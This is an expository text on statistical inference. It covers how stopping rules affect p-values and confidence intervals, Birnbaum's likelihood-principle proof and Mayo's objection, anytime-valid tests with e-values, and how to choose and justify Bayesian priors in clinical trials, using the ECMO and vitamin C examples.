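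Begg's five values are only part of the published range. Connor's teaching slides, *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trial Design*, list twelve numbers from 0.00049 to 1.000 for the same data, and a thirteenth entry, "undefined". One of the twelve, 0.5, appears to come from treating the trial as a procedure for picking a winner. Ware and Epstein had pointed out that such a procedure would pick ECMO half the time if the treatments were equally good. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, a published reply to Ware, objected that this 50% does not depend on the data. It would have been the same if the groups had been equal in size and everyone in one had died while everyone in the other had survived.

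Later trials supported ECMO, though less dramatically. In Ware's trial at two Harvard hospitals, all nine babies randomised to ECMO survived, as did six of the ten randomised to conventional treatment. In a larger British trial, according to Connor, 63 of 93 babies survived with ECMO and 38 of 92 without it. Berry thought that the Michigan results, together with earlier patients' records, had already been ample evidence. But those records had led Ware to expect fewer than six survivors among the ten conventionally treated babies, since 11 of 13 similar babies at the two hospitals had died in 1982 and 1983.

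### Confidence intervals

Confidence intervals are built from tests, so they also change with the plan. If the researchers had been waiting for each treatment to win 4 pairs, the 95% interval for vitamin C's success rate θ would run from 0.544 to 0.932, instead of from 0.501 to 0.932. Under the two-stage plan with a p-value of 0.085, the interval would include 0.5.

Ware's trial ended before the event that its formula requires, a fourth death on ECMO. The plan was to randomise until four babies had died in one group, and then to give every new baby the other treatment until four had died on that too or enough had survived to establish its superiority. When the trial ended, 28 babies had survived on ECMO and one had died. Ware could therefore state only that the p-value was below 0.05, and could not calculate the planned confidence interval. He instead used a likelihood-based method, which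 stopping early does not invalidate. With 95% confidence, it estimated that ECMO raised the survival rate by at least 13 percentage points.

Some methods are less sensitive to the plan than others. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, tested several kinds of interval on adaptive designs, using the Michigan trial as an example. They concluded that analysts should not ignore the design, but found that intervals based on likelihood ratios changed little with the design and performed well in trials of moderate size.

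Even with the plan settled, the statistician has to choose a method for calculating the interval. For 17 fixed pairs, the interval from 0.501 to 0.932 comes from a method that guarantees a coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) of at least 95%. A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives 0.53 to 0.90. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but lower for some values of θ. The simplest textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.56 to 0.97, and its coverage in trials this small is often well below 95%.

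Coverage alone cannot identify a good method. A computer program could calculate a sound 95% interval 95% of the time and otherwise, at random, ignore the data and report that θ lies between 2 and 3, which is impossible for a probability. The program would still cover the truth at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so it would meet the definition of a 90% confidence interval. But anyone who received the answer "2 to 3" would know it was wrong. Frequentists exclude such methods by adding requirements, for example that intervals be short or that the tests behind them have high power, but these still leave more than one reasonable interval for the vitamin C data.

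### When the plan is missing

Published papers often omit the plan, but a reader can look for signs of it. One is an unexplained sample size, such as 17 pairs. Another is a p-value that doesn't match the reported counts under a fixed sample size. If a paper reports 13 and 4 with p = 0.021, the researchers did not calculate the p-value for a fixed sample of 17. If they registered the trial in advance, the reader can compare the registered size and stopping rule with what happened. The order of the results can also rule out a plan. If vitamin C won the last pair, the researchers were not waiting for the placebo's fourth win. An unexplained stop with a p-value just under 0.05 suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone kept checking the results.

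Nobody can calculate the p-value without knowing the plan. Berger and Berry imagine an investigator who dies after reporting the data but before reporting the design. They add that unplanned decisions cause the same difficulty, as when researchers stop a trial of an athlete's foot treatment because the first 30 patients have lost their toenails. Berry argues that dropouts and departures from the protocol make exact calculations impossible in general, and that statisticians "usually pretend" the data came from a procedure that would have produced them.

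A reader can still calculate the p-value under each plausible plan and report the range. For the three plans above, the range is 0.021 to 0.085. This works only if the list of plans is reasonably complete, because a plan with many stages could raise the upper end towards 1.

Some quantities, such as the Bayes factor, can be calculated without knowing the stopping rule. The likelihoods under the three plans differ only by a constant multiplier, which is 560 instead of 2,380 for the plan that waits for four wins each. This multiplier cancels in the Bayes factor, which is therefore 3.7 in favour of an effect under all three plans.

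The same Bayes factor also gives a cautious p-value that is valid for every stopping rule. If the null hypothesis is true and the researchers chose the prior before the trial, the probability that the Bayes factor would ever reach 3.7, however long they continued, is at most 1/3.7, or 0.27. A p-value of 0.27 is much weaker evidence than 0.049. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid, and *Regularized e-processes* (2024) applies such a method to the survival counts from Ware's trial. These methods do not protect against unreported data. If the researchers ran three vitamin C trials and published only the one with 13 wins, both the likelihood and the 0.27 would overstate the evidence.

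## Choosing when to stop: should the stopping rule affect the conclusion?

A stopping rule determines when data collection ends. In the vitamin C trial, the p-value for 13 wins and 4 losses is 0.049 if the researchers planned to stop after 17 pairs, but 0.021 if they planned to stop once each treatment had won at least 4. A Bayesian who starts with a 50% probability of no effect, and the same spread of possible effects as before, ends with a 21% probability of no effect under either plan.

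The likelihoods under the two plans differ only in a constant multiplier, 2,380 or 560, which cancels in Bayes' theorem whatever the prior, provided both plans use the same one.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove the result for stopping rules in general. A rule depends only on results the researchers have already seen. Given those 17 results, the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether vitamin C works, so stopping adds no information. The argument fails if the decision draws on other knowledge about the hypothesis. If the researchers stopped because a colleague had told them about a successful trial elsewhere, a Bayesian would have to take that into account.

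Savage and two psychologists, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, drew the practical conclusion in 1963 that "it is entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven", which sounds to frequentists like permission to cheat.

### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's proof

According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence that an experiment's data provide about a parameter θ. Two results with proportional likelihoods are therefore the same evidence about θ, even if they come from different experiments. Bayesians derive this principle from Bayes' theorem. Frequentist methods violate it, because p-values and confidence intervals also depend on the probabilities of results that did not occur.

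In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two simpler principles that many frequentists accept. One of them, the conditionality principle, concerns experiments that researchers choose at random. Gandenberger illustrates it in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* with a laboratory that has two precise thermometers and a poor one. John owns one of the precise ones and always uses it. You and another colleague toss a coin for the other precise one, and you win. You and John then get identical readings from identical samples, and John's result is barely statistically significant. John argues that yours is not significant, because you might have got the poor thermometer.

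John has a point if the only aim is the best long-run performance. The most powerful test for the whole procedure, including the coin toss, allows more errors with the poor thermometer and fewer with the good one. Most statisticians, including most frequentists, still find John's conclusion absurd. Under the conditionality principle, your reading is the same evidence it would have been without the coin toss.

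The sufficiency principle lets statisticians ignore details of the data that carry no information about θ. If the researchers fixed the number of pairs at 17 in advance and vitamin C won 13, all 2,380 possible orders of wins and losses are equally probable, whatever θ is. The order therefore carries no information about θ, and two such trials with the same number of wins provide the same evidence about it.

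Applied to the vitamin C trial, Birnbaum's proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the researchers toss a coin to choose between the fixed plan and the plan that waits for four wins each. Either plan could end with 13 wins and 4 losses.
2. Suppose a reader learns that this happened, but not under which plan. The probability that it was the fixed plan is 2,380 / (2,380 + 560), or 81%, whatever θ is. Finding out which plan it was would tell the reader nothing about θ. By the sufficiency principle, the two results are the same evidence.
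3. By the conditionality principle, each result is also the same evidence as it would have been if the researchers had chosen that plan without a coin.
4. So 13 wins and 4 losses are the same evidence under either plan.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. If the proof is sound, 0.049 and 0.021 cannot both measure the strength of the evidence.

Birnbaum came to dislike the conclusion, which he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He continued to favour frequentist methods because likelihoods alone gave him no way to control how often an interpretation would be wrong.

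### Mayo's objection and Gandenberger's reply

Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, argues that the proof's conclusion does not follow. ("Strong" distinguishes the principle from a weaker one that covers only results of the same experiment.) A frequentist analysing the whole coin-toss experiment would average the two p-values and report 0.035 for either result, which satisfies the sufficiency principle. The conditionality principle then requires the frequentist to report instead the p-value for the plan the researchers actually followed, which is 0.049 or 0.021. Neither step makes these two values equal. In Mayo's view, the proof seems to work only because it treats the averaged and unaveraged p-values as the same.

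Gandenberger, replying to earlier versions of this argument, says it is a mistake to read Birnbaum's principles as instructions for calculating. Birnbaum claimed only that certain results are equivalent as evidence, and claims of equivalence cannot contradict one another. A frequentist who measures evidence with p-values cannot follow both principles, but Gandenberger thinks this conflict is what Birnbaum set out to prove.

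*Statistical Science* published Mayo's paper in 2014 with comments from other statisticians, who did not agree either. In his *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), Philip Dawid accused Mayo of "attacking a straw man" for the same reason as Gandenberger. Another *Discussion* with the same title (2014) accepted Mayo's reasoning but doubted that it completely refuted the theorem.

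Gandenberger is right about the logic, since Birnbaum did state his principles as equivalences. But frequentists accepted the conditionality principle because of examples like the thermometers. These examples show that it is absurd to let an instrument nobody used affect the result, but not that the design of the experiment actually performed has no effect on the evidence. Mayo can therefore agree that we should analyse the actual experiment without accepting the stronger claim about equivalence.

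Other critics tried to block the proof by restricting its principles. James Durbin limited the conditionality principle, and John Kalbfleisch allowed the sufficiency principle only for experiments without a random choice between components. Gandenberger's proof avoids both restrictions. It replaces the sufficiency principle with the claim that splitting an experiment into two steps makes no difference if every result keeps the same probability. For example, you could spin a wheel with many coloured regions, or toss a weighted coin to pick a group of regions and then spin a wheel that has only those. Either way, the colour you land on would tell you the same about the sizes of the regions.

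Even so, Gandenberger advises against using these proofs to condemn frequentist methods. The proofs imply at most that such methods do not measure evidence, and Neyman and Pearson offered their methods as rules of behaviour. In Gandenberger and Hennig (2013), *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof*, Gandenberger suggests that frequentists could accept Birnbaum's conclusion and reply that controlling error rates matters more.

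### Testing until p falls below 0.05

The frequentist argument for taking the stopping rule into account is that ignoring it can produce a great many false positives. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of how often someone who keeps testing as data accumulate will get a significant result when there is no effect. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives figures for a researcher who tests after every pair and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less:

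| Number of tests, one after each pair | False positives, counting which treatment wins each pair | False positives, measuring the size of each difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The middle column, which applies to trials like the vitamin C one, rises more slowly because few results are possible early on. In the first ten pairs, p can drop below 0.05 only if one side wins the first six pairs or eight of the first nine. Measurements of size, by contrast, can produce a small p-value at any point.

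The rate keeps rising with more tests. In a simulation of a fair coin, with a test after every toss and a limit of 500 tosses, p fell below 0.05 at some point in about 30% of runs and below 0.01 in about 9%. With no limit, a researcher measuring a quantity whose true average is zero is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually.

Mayo describes a researcher who measures until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for p = 0.05, and stops after 169 measurements. The likelihood is proportional to that of the same result from a trial with 169 measurements fixed in advance, so under the likelihood principle the two results provide the same evidence. But this researcher's method was bound to reach the threshold whether or not there was an effect. David Cox thought this example "enough to refute the strong likelihood principle".

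Bayesians can answer that the example discredits p-values, because a Bayes factor does not treat 1.96 standard errors as strong evidence here. Suppose the prior for the true average is a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as a single measurement. After 169 measurements, a result of 1.96 standard errors then gives a Bayes factor of about 1.9 in favour of no effect. For odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an effect, the average would have to be 3.0 standard errors from zero after 10 measurements and 3.3 after 169. The required deviation grows with the sample, so a researcher who keeps sampling is not guaranteed to reach it.

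### Why a ratio of 20 to 1 misleads at most 5% of the time

A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the data under two hypotheses. If a null hypothesis is true and fully specified, the probability that the ratio against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however long the researchers continue collecting data. The probability of ever reaching a misleading ratio of 20 is therefore at most 5%, and for a ratio of 100 it is at most 1%.

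The vitamin C trial illustrates the proof. The ratio compares the hypothesis that vitamin C wins 75% of pairs with the hypothesis of no effect, under which it wins 50%. Each win multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, and other sequences that reach 20 take longer.

Each sequence of wins and losses that ends when the ratio first reaches 20 is at least 20 times as probable if vitamin C wins 75% of pairs as it is if vitamin C does nothing. A trial can follow only one of these sequences, so under the 75% hypothesis their probabilities add up to at most 1. Under the null hypothesis they therefore add up to at most 1/20.

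The same bound applies to a Bayes factor that averages over a range of effects instead of using a single alternative such as 75%, as long as the researchers fix the prior before they see the data. The actual error rate is usually lower than 1/k, partly because the ratio tends to jump past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. In the coin simulation, a researcher comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 55% of the time got a ratio of 20 or more against the fair coin in only about 3% of runs.

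The bound is a frequentist guarantee because it limits how often a method misleads over many repetitions. A Bayesian who stops at will and reports only ratios of 20 or more has a false positive rate of at most 5%, even without planning for it. This greatly weakens Cox's example, provided that the null hypothesis is fully specified.

### Where the guarantee weakens

Many null hypotheses leave a parameter unspecified. In the ECMO trials, the null hypothesis is that babies are equally likely to survive on either treatment, but it does not specify the survival rate, so a Bayesian has to put a prior on that rate too. Hendriksen and colleagues point out that the bound then holds only on average over this prior. If the prior makes the true survival rate improbable, the false positive rate can exceed 1/k. A regulator deciding on a drug would want the bound to hold whatever the true rate is.

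The guarantee also needs a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. Some standard default priors, such as the common 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ, are improper. Their total is infinite, so the "at most 1" step in the proof no longer applies.

That prior is harmless in one important case, testing whether an average is zero. There, σ plays the same role under both hypotheses, and changing the unit of measurement does not affect the Bayes factor. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the bound then holds for every value of σ, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the unit. For example, researchers may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because that sum depends on the unit.

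Other default priors depend on the stopping rule itself. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives one prior for a coin's probability of heads if the number of tosses is fixed, and a different, improper prior if the researcher tosses until a fixed number of heads appears. A Bayesian who follows this rule can get different posteriors from the same tosses because the priors differ, even though the constants 2,380 and 560 cancel.

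De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a similar difficulty in a fertiliser experiment. A researcher plans to test 40 pots of wheat but looks at the results after 23. A popular default prior for this analysis depends on the doses used so far. It is unclear whether the researcher should use the prior for 23 pots or for 40, and the two priors give different answers.

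De Heide and Grünwald also tested a 2014 claim by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that optional stopping, which means looking at the results to decide whether to continue, is no problem for Bayesians. Rouder simulated thousands of experiments, some with an effect and some without, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds remained accurate, since among experiments that ended at 10 to 1 for an effect, about ten had a real effect for every one that did not.

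Rouder drew the size of each real effect from the same prior he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation with one fixed effect, a fertiliser that raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping, experiments that stopped early had odds well above the true ones.

A Bayesian who sincerely believes the prior can dismiss this, because the fixed 1.3 metres is only one of the many possibilities the prior covers. But few people sincerely believe default priors. If the default prior from the wheat test is applied to maize that normally grows to 2 metres, it gives a chance of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser adds 6 metres or more. For a fixed number of tosses, Jeffreys's prior makes a coin that almost always lands on the same side about ten times as probable as a nearly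 fair one. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that it makes favourable, and most refused.

Subjective Bayesians, whose priors frequentists find hardest to accept, are therefore the ones who can most consistently ignore the stopping rule. Default priors were partly an attempt to answer the charge of subjectivity, but Bayesians who use them often have to be as careful about stopping as frequentists. Even subjective Bayesians have some reason to be careful. De Finetti and Savage both admitted that people's priors are vague, and de Heide and Grünwald's results suggest that conclusions are more sensitive to the prior after optional stopping than with a fixed sample.

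### Private intentions and public protocols

Berger and Berry use the stopping rule to argue that frequentist inference is itself subjective. They point out that a p-value depends on the investigator's intentions, that few readers realise this, and that the subjective input comes from the person who produced the data instead of the person interpreting it. Even a close observer of the experiment might not know whether the investigator stopped because 17 pairs were planned, because the evidence looked sufficient, or because of an appointment or a lack of money.

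Frequentists reply that a stopping rule is as much a part of the method as the dose. It determines what the researchers would have done if the results had been different, and they can write it down before they start. In 1974 the British epidemiologist Klim McPherson stressed that a trial's protocol should state the number and timing of the planned looks at the data, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Anyone with the protocol can then calculate the error rates without knowing what the investigator was thinking.

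Some of Berger and Berry's examples are also less damaging than they seem. If the money ran out after pair 17 and would have done so whatever the results, the trial had the same false positive rate as one with 17 planned pairs. The reason for stopping matters only if it is connected to the results.

This reply works well for registered clinical trials, but less well for a laboratory researcher who looks at the results now and then without a plan. Such a researcher might not know what they would have done if vitamin C had done better in 12 pairs instead of 13. In that case nobody can calculate the error rate, and Berger and Berry's charge holds.

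A protocol also does not settle whether the plan should affect the conclusion. In the two-stage plan, the researchers never needed the 27 extra pairs, yet planning for them raised the p-value from 0.049 to 0.085. Even when a protocol makes the second stage public, a Bayesian can still ask why pairs that nobody recruited should weaken the evidence from those that took part. Frequentists answer that 8.5% is how often the plan misleads. The dispute then returns to Birnbaum's question of whether such a rate measures evidence.

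### Tests that allow early looks, and what they cost

Researchers have good reasons to analyse data before a trial's planned end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains that the evidence may show which treatment is better long before then, and that continuing the trial would keep patients on the inferior one. Frequentists therefore use sequential designs with stricter thresholds for significance.

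McPherson calculated that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%. Requiring p < 0.0107 at each look brings it back to 5%. A trial that reaches its tenth look with p = 0.03 then has no significant result, although the same data would be significant in a trial with a single planned look. The calculation assumes ten looks, so the 5% rate is no longer guaranteed if researchers add an eleventh.

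Anytime-valid tests remove this restriction, because their guarantee holds even if nobody wrote down a stopping rule. Many use e-values, which are numbers calculated from the data that are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the null is true, an e-value will therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of cases. A likelihood ratio against a fully specified null hypothesis is an e-value, and recalculating it after each new observation gives a test that is valid whenever the researcher stops.

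E-values also help when the null hypothesis leaves a quantity unspecified, such as the survival rate in the ECMO trials. Hendriksen and colleagues describe safe testing, which Grünwald and others developed. For any prior on the effect, this method finds a matching prior on the unknown quantities in the null hypothesis, so that the error guarantee holds whatever their values. The matching prior may not resemble anyone's beliefs.

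The guarantee covers what Hendriksen and colleagues call optional continuation, which is weaker than permission to stop at any moment. After seeing the result of one trial, researchers can decide whether to run another, and if they do, they can multiply the e-values. For example, e-values of 4 and 5 give 20, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Multiplying ordinary p-values does not give a valid p-value.

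Allowing early stopping usually requires a larger maximum sample. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting vitamin C's benefit if it wins 75% of pairs, and they test only for benefit. They can test exactly 23 pairs and reject the null hypothesis if vitamin C wins at least 16. Or they can stop as soon as the likelihood ratio for 75% against no effect reaches 20, and give up if it hasn't done so after 32 pairs.

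| | 23 pairs, fixed | Stop at a ratio of 20, or after 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a 75% success rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Largest possible number of pairs | 23 | 32 |
| Average number of pairs if the success rate is 75% | 23 | 20 |
| Average number of pairs if vitamin C does nothing | 23 | 31.5 |

The anytime-valid test needs up to 39% more pairs, but it finishes sooner on average if vitamin C works as well as expected. If vitamin C does nothing, the trial nearly always runs to the end, unless the researchers add a rule for giving up early. They may also continue past 32 pairs if more money arrives, which the fixed design does not allow. With 13 wins and 4 losses the ratio would be 12, so the researchers would continue unless it had already reached 20. The fixed 17-pair trial would end there with a significant result.

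Allowing a study to stop in favour of the null hypothesis can reduce the number of observations it needs. De Heide and Grünwald discuss simulations by the psychologist Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues, who collected at least 20 observations and then stopped once the odds for or against the null hypothesis were high enough. When the real effect was at least 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold of 7 to 1 missed it less than 4% of the time. The average sample was considerably smaller than for a conventional test designed for the same error rates.

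Companies that run online experiments have a strong interest in such methods, because their data arrive continuously and they want to watch the results. In *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, the Yahoo researchers Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) propose declaring an effect only after it has been significant at several looks instead of one. This allows a less strict threshold at each look and avoids assumptions about the experiment that may be impossible to check beforehand. The drawback is delay, since even a strong effect has to pass the threshold more than once.

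## Choosing a prior and justifying it

Anyone who wants a posterior has to choose a prior before seeing the data and then justify it to others. What counts as a good justification depends on the kind of prior.

Analysts use a default prior when they have no relevant information, or prefer not to use what they have. They justify it by citing the formal rule that produces it and how well that rule has worked in similar problems. A sceptical prior gives little probability to large effects. Analysts usually justify it by pointing to repeated failures of closely related drugs, or to a mechanism likely to bring only a small improvement on existing treatment. An informative prior summarises evidence about the quantity under study, mostly from earlier trials but sometimes from laboratory measurements or expert judgement. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology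 in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), advises companies seeking US approval for a drug on all three kinds of prior.

Knowledge of how a disease works can also justify using one group's results in the analysis of another. For two diabetes drugs, FDA reviewers accepted adult data in supporting analyses of trials in children. They judged the underlying disease similar enough in both groups, although type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children.

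### Twelve responders out of twenty

Suppose 12 of 20 patients respond to a new drug, while 40% of patients respond to the usual treatment. In an earlier trial of the new drug, 30 of 100 patients responded. What is the drug's true response rate?

Bayesians often describe beliefs about a rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) explains that they work like imaginary patients: a who responded and b who did not. Updating only requires adding the real patients to the imaginary ones. If y of n patients respond, the posterior mean is

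(a + y) / (a + b + n)

A flat prior, which treats all response rates as equally plausible, has a = b = 1 and gives a posterior mean of 13/22, or 0.59. An analyst who gives each patient in the earlier trial the same weight as a new one sets a = 30 and b = 70, and gets a posterior mean of 42/120, or 0.35. Another analyst thinks the earlier trial is only partly relevant and gives it the weight of 10 patients, so a = 3 and b = 7, and the posterior mean is 15/30, or 0.50.

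The sum a + b is the prior's effective sample size, the number of patients whose results would carry as much information as the prior. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted by the prior's effective sample size and the number of patients in the trial. With a prior worth 10 patients and a trial of 20, the prior gets a third of the weight, so the posterior mean is 1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.50.

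The table also includes a sceptic who expects the new drug to be about as good as the usual treatment and is about 95% sure that its response rate lies between 25% and 55%. This prior carries about as much weight as data from 40 patients.

| Prior | Effective sample size | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Probability that the drug beats 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 96% |
| Earlier trial, discounted | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 86% |
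| Sceptical | 40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 85% |
| Earlier trial, full weight | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 13% |

If the company develops the drug further only when it is 95% sure that the drug beats the usual treatment, it goes ahead only under the flat prior. If the prior gives the earlier trial full weight, that trial outweighs the new one, and the company concludes that the drug is probably worse than the usual treatment.

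### Defending the discount

The counts from the two trials don't show that the earlier one deserves the weight of 10 patients. If both trials gave the same dose to the same kind of patient and defined a response in the same way, they can be pooled as 42 responders among 120 patients, and discounting the earlier one throws away most of the evidence. If the earlier trial used a dose too low to work, its results may deserve no weight. An analyst who chooses 10 has to explain why an earlier patient should count a tenth as much as a new one.

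The FDA lists the differences that matter: who could enter the trial, which outcome the researchers measured and how, how old the data are, and whether other care has changed since. It puts more trust in earlier randomised comparisons than in a single group of past patients, and prefers records of individual patients, which allow analysts to adjust for differences such as age. These considerations can show that 100 is too many or 0 too few, but they rarely lead to an exact number. Analysts therefore need to give a reason for their choice and check how much it affects the conclusion.

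Analysts can also let the agreement between the trials determine the discount, for example by using a mixture prior. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% probability to the earlier trial being fully relevant, and otherwise uses the flat prior. The probability of exactly 12 responders in 20 is 0.7% under the prior from the earlier trial and 4.8% under the flat one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the earlier trial is relevant falls from 50% to 12%, and the posterior mean is 0.56. If only 6 patients had responded, in line with the earlier trial, the probability that it is relevant would have risen to 79%.

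This method protects against an earlier trial that turns out to be a poor guide, but the analyst still chooses the starting probability. If that probability were 90% instead of 50%, the posterior mean for 12 responders would be 0.46. The FDA calls such methods dynamic and notes that they require the analyst to specify more quantities than a fixed discount does.

### Asking experts

When data are scarce, analysts can ask experts. In a structured elicitation, a statistician trains the experts, asks them for specific numbers and fits a probability distribution to their answers. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that the response rate lies between 10% and 55%, with 5% probability on each side of that range. A beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 7 fits this closely, so the doctor's opinion counts as much as data from 10 patients. A doctor who is 90% sure that the rate lies between 23% and 38% claims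 as much knowledge as data from 100 patients would provide, and it is reasonable to ask where that knowledge came from.

Berger describes an early 1990s study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities, some with almost no data. Although the experts were engineers with a good grasp of statistics, eliciting their opinions was extremely difficult and expensive. At first they stated far too little uncertainty, and different experts' priors almost never overlapped. Asking a scientist for likely values of an unknown quantity will almost certainly produce a different prior from asking for predictions of future data and working backwards.

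In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Berger (2006) points out that a good elicitation involves too much discussion for any paper to report in full, and that most papers give only a cursory account. Readers can see the prior, but they have to trust that the elicitation behind it was sound. This weakens the claim that stating a prior openly exposes it to criticism, at least when the prior rests mainly on opinion. A prior built from published trials does not have this problem.

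The FDA gives elicitation a limited role. It suggests companies might use a formal exercise to find out how far experts agree on how much earlier evidence to use. It advises companies to consult the agency first and fix the procedure in advance.

### Expert conviction and background knowledge

David Cox accepted the use of prior knowledge but objected to figures like the surgeons' 99%, whose source nobody had asked about. In the conversation Mayo quotes, she says researchers should use existing knowledge, and Cox replies "Knowledge yes". Elsewhere he wrote that expert opinion without a firm basis in evidence "may be forcibly expressed but is in fact fragile".

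Effective sample size makes Cox's question concrete. Suppose the surgeons are 99% sure that more than half of patients do better with the operation than without it. Someone starting from a flat prior would need to see six out of six patients do better to be that sure. Surgeons who have seen such evidence can present it, but if they have only a strong impression, the prior gives that impression the weight of six patients nobody observed.

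Cox wanted to keep prior information out of the analysis so that the result would remain valid "even if the prior information is totally wrong". Andrew Gelman replied in 2012 that this goes wrong when the prior information is much stronger than the data. If 12 of the 20 babies born in a village one year are girls, a flat prior gives a posterior mean of 59% for the share of girls. That is a poor forecast for the following year, because birth records show about 49%. A prior equivalent to 10,000 births from those records gives 49.02%.

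Cox would probably have agreed about the village, since birth records are the kind of knowledge he accepted. Gelman allowed that researchers might use such information informally, without a prior. Mayo prefers this informal use, and would apply background knowledge when checking a result for errors instead of combining that knowledge with the data.

Gelman also wanted other researchers to report their likelihoods without priors, because he would otherwise have to "divide away" their priors before doing his own analysis. In the drug example, anyone who has the prior and the whole posterior can easily do this by subtracting 3 and 7 from 15 and 15, which recovers the 12 responders and 8 non-responders. They could not recover these counts if the posterior were reported only as its mean of 0.50.

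The hard cases fall between the village and surgeon examples. The 30 responders out of 100 are real evidence, but their relevance is uncertain. Cox would keep them separate from the analysis of the new trial, while a Bayesian would include them in the prior and justify how much to discount them. Keeping them separate avoids a debatable discount, but the company still has to weigh 60% against 30% when it decides what to do.

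### Default priors as a reply to the charge of subjectivity

In a 2006 *Bayesian Analysis* article, published with several replies, Berger's main argument for default priors is that scientists want statistics to validate their work impartially, as do regulators. In the fuel economy study, which concerned government regulation, the quantities given default priors were mostly the politically contentious ones. Default priors also save experts' time. Berger reports that in his work on computer models, about 15 unknown quantities needed a default prior for every one that needed an elicited prior.

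Some default priors also do well by frequentist standards. A psychiatrist asked Berger how to estimate the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease when the disease rate and the test's two error rates are all uncertain. Berger suggested Harold Jeffreys's prior, with a = b = 1/2 for each of the three rates, and simulated data from 20 patients for each rate. In the three settings he reports, the 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Intervals from a standard frequentist method missed it between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time and were wider on average.

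The statistician Larry Wasserman, quoted in Metzger's *Objective Bayes is Objective*, defines objective Bayesian inference as Bayesian methods with "good frequency properties". Berger does not go quite so far. He points out that in some problems, any method that guarantees 95% coverage must sometimes report that the answer could be any number.

The oldest objection to default priors is that a flat prior stops being flat when someone changes the scale, for example by squaring a success rate. The same problem arises when researchers compare two groups. If they use independent flat priors for the response rates on a drug and a placebo, the prior for the difference peaks at zero and gives a 25% probability to a difference of more than 50 percentage points, which few doctors would believe. The FDA therefore asks companies to work out what their priors imply for the quantities they care about.

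The choice between default priors hardly matters when there is enough data and the observed rate is near the middle of the scale. For 12 responders in 20, the posterior mean is 0.591 with the flat prior and 0.595 with Jeffreys's. The choice matters more for rare events. If none of 20 patients has a particular side effect, the posterior mean for its rate is 4.5% with the flat prior and 2.4% with Jeffreys's. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the odds, another natural scale, gives no valid posterior in this case, because the posterior's total probability would be infinite.

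Berger thinks rescaling is a logical problem that rarely matters in practice, and worries more about invalid posteriors. Many analysts try to avoid these by choosing a very spread-out prior with a finite total, but Berger warns that this can hide the problem instead of solving it. For example, when an analyst uses one popular prior of this kind to estimate how much results vary between hospitals, spreading the prior out further concentrates the posterior closer to zero, as if the hospitals did not differ. Gelman, in a 2006 blog post about Berger's article, agreed with much of it but preferred vague priors with a finite total, together with checks of the model against the data. Under either approach, calling a prior vague or default does not justify it, and the analyst has to show how it behaves in the problem at hand.

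Other Bayesians objected mainly to the word "objective". In *Science, subjectivity and software*, O'Hagan (2006) called the approach a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted the language was deliberately inflammatory. In *Coherence and calibration*, Draper (2006) argued that all Bayesian work is subjective and that vague priors produce accurate error rates only in some cases.

Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, made the fullest case against default priors. He charged that the label "objective" coerces readers because it excuses the analyst from defending an assumption. The rules for choosing default priors contradict one another, so somebody has to choose among them. Berger proposed publishing a single recommended prior for each situation, and Kadane asked whether there was a principle behind this or "only the personal recommendations of a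 particular group of authors". He added that some default priors violate the likelihood principle because they depend on the design of the experiment.

Berger replied that readers can judge an analysis much more quickly when it uses well-studied default priors, because they do not have to check how each prior arose. He also rather liked Kadane's suggestion to replace the word "objective" with "interpersonal".

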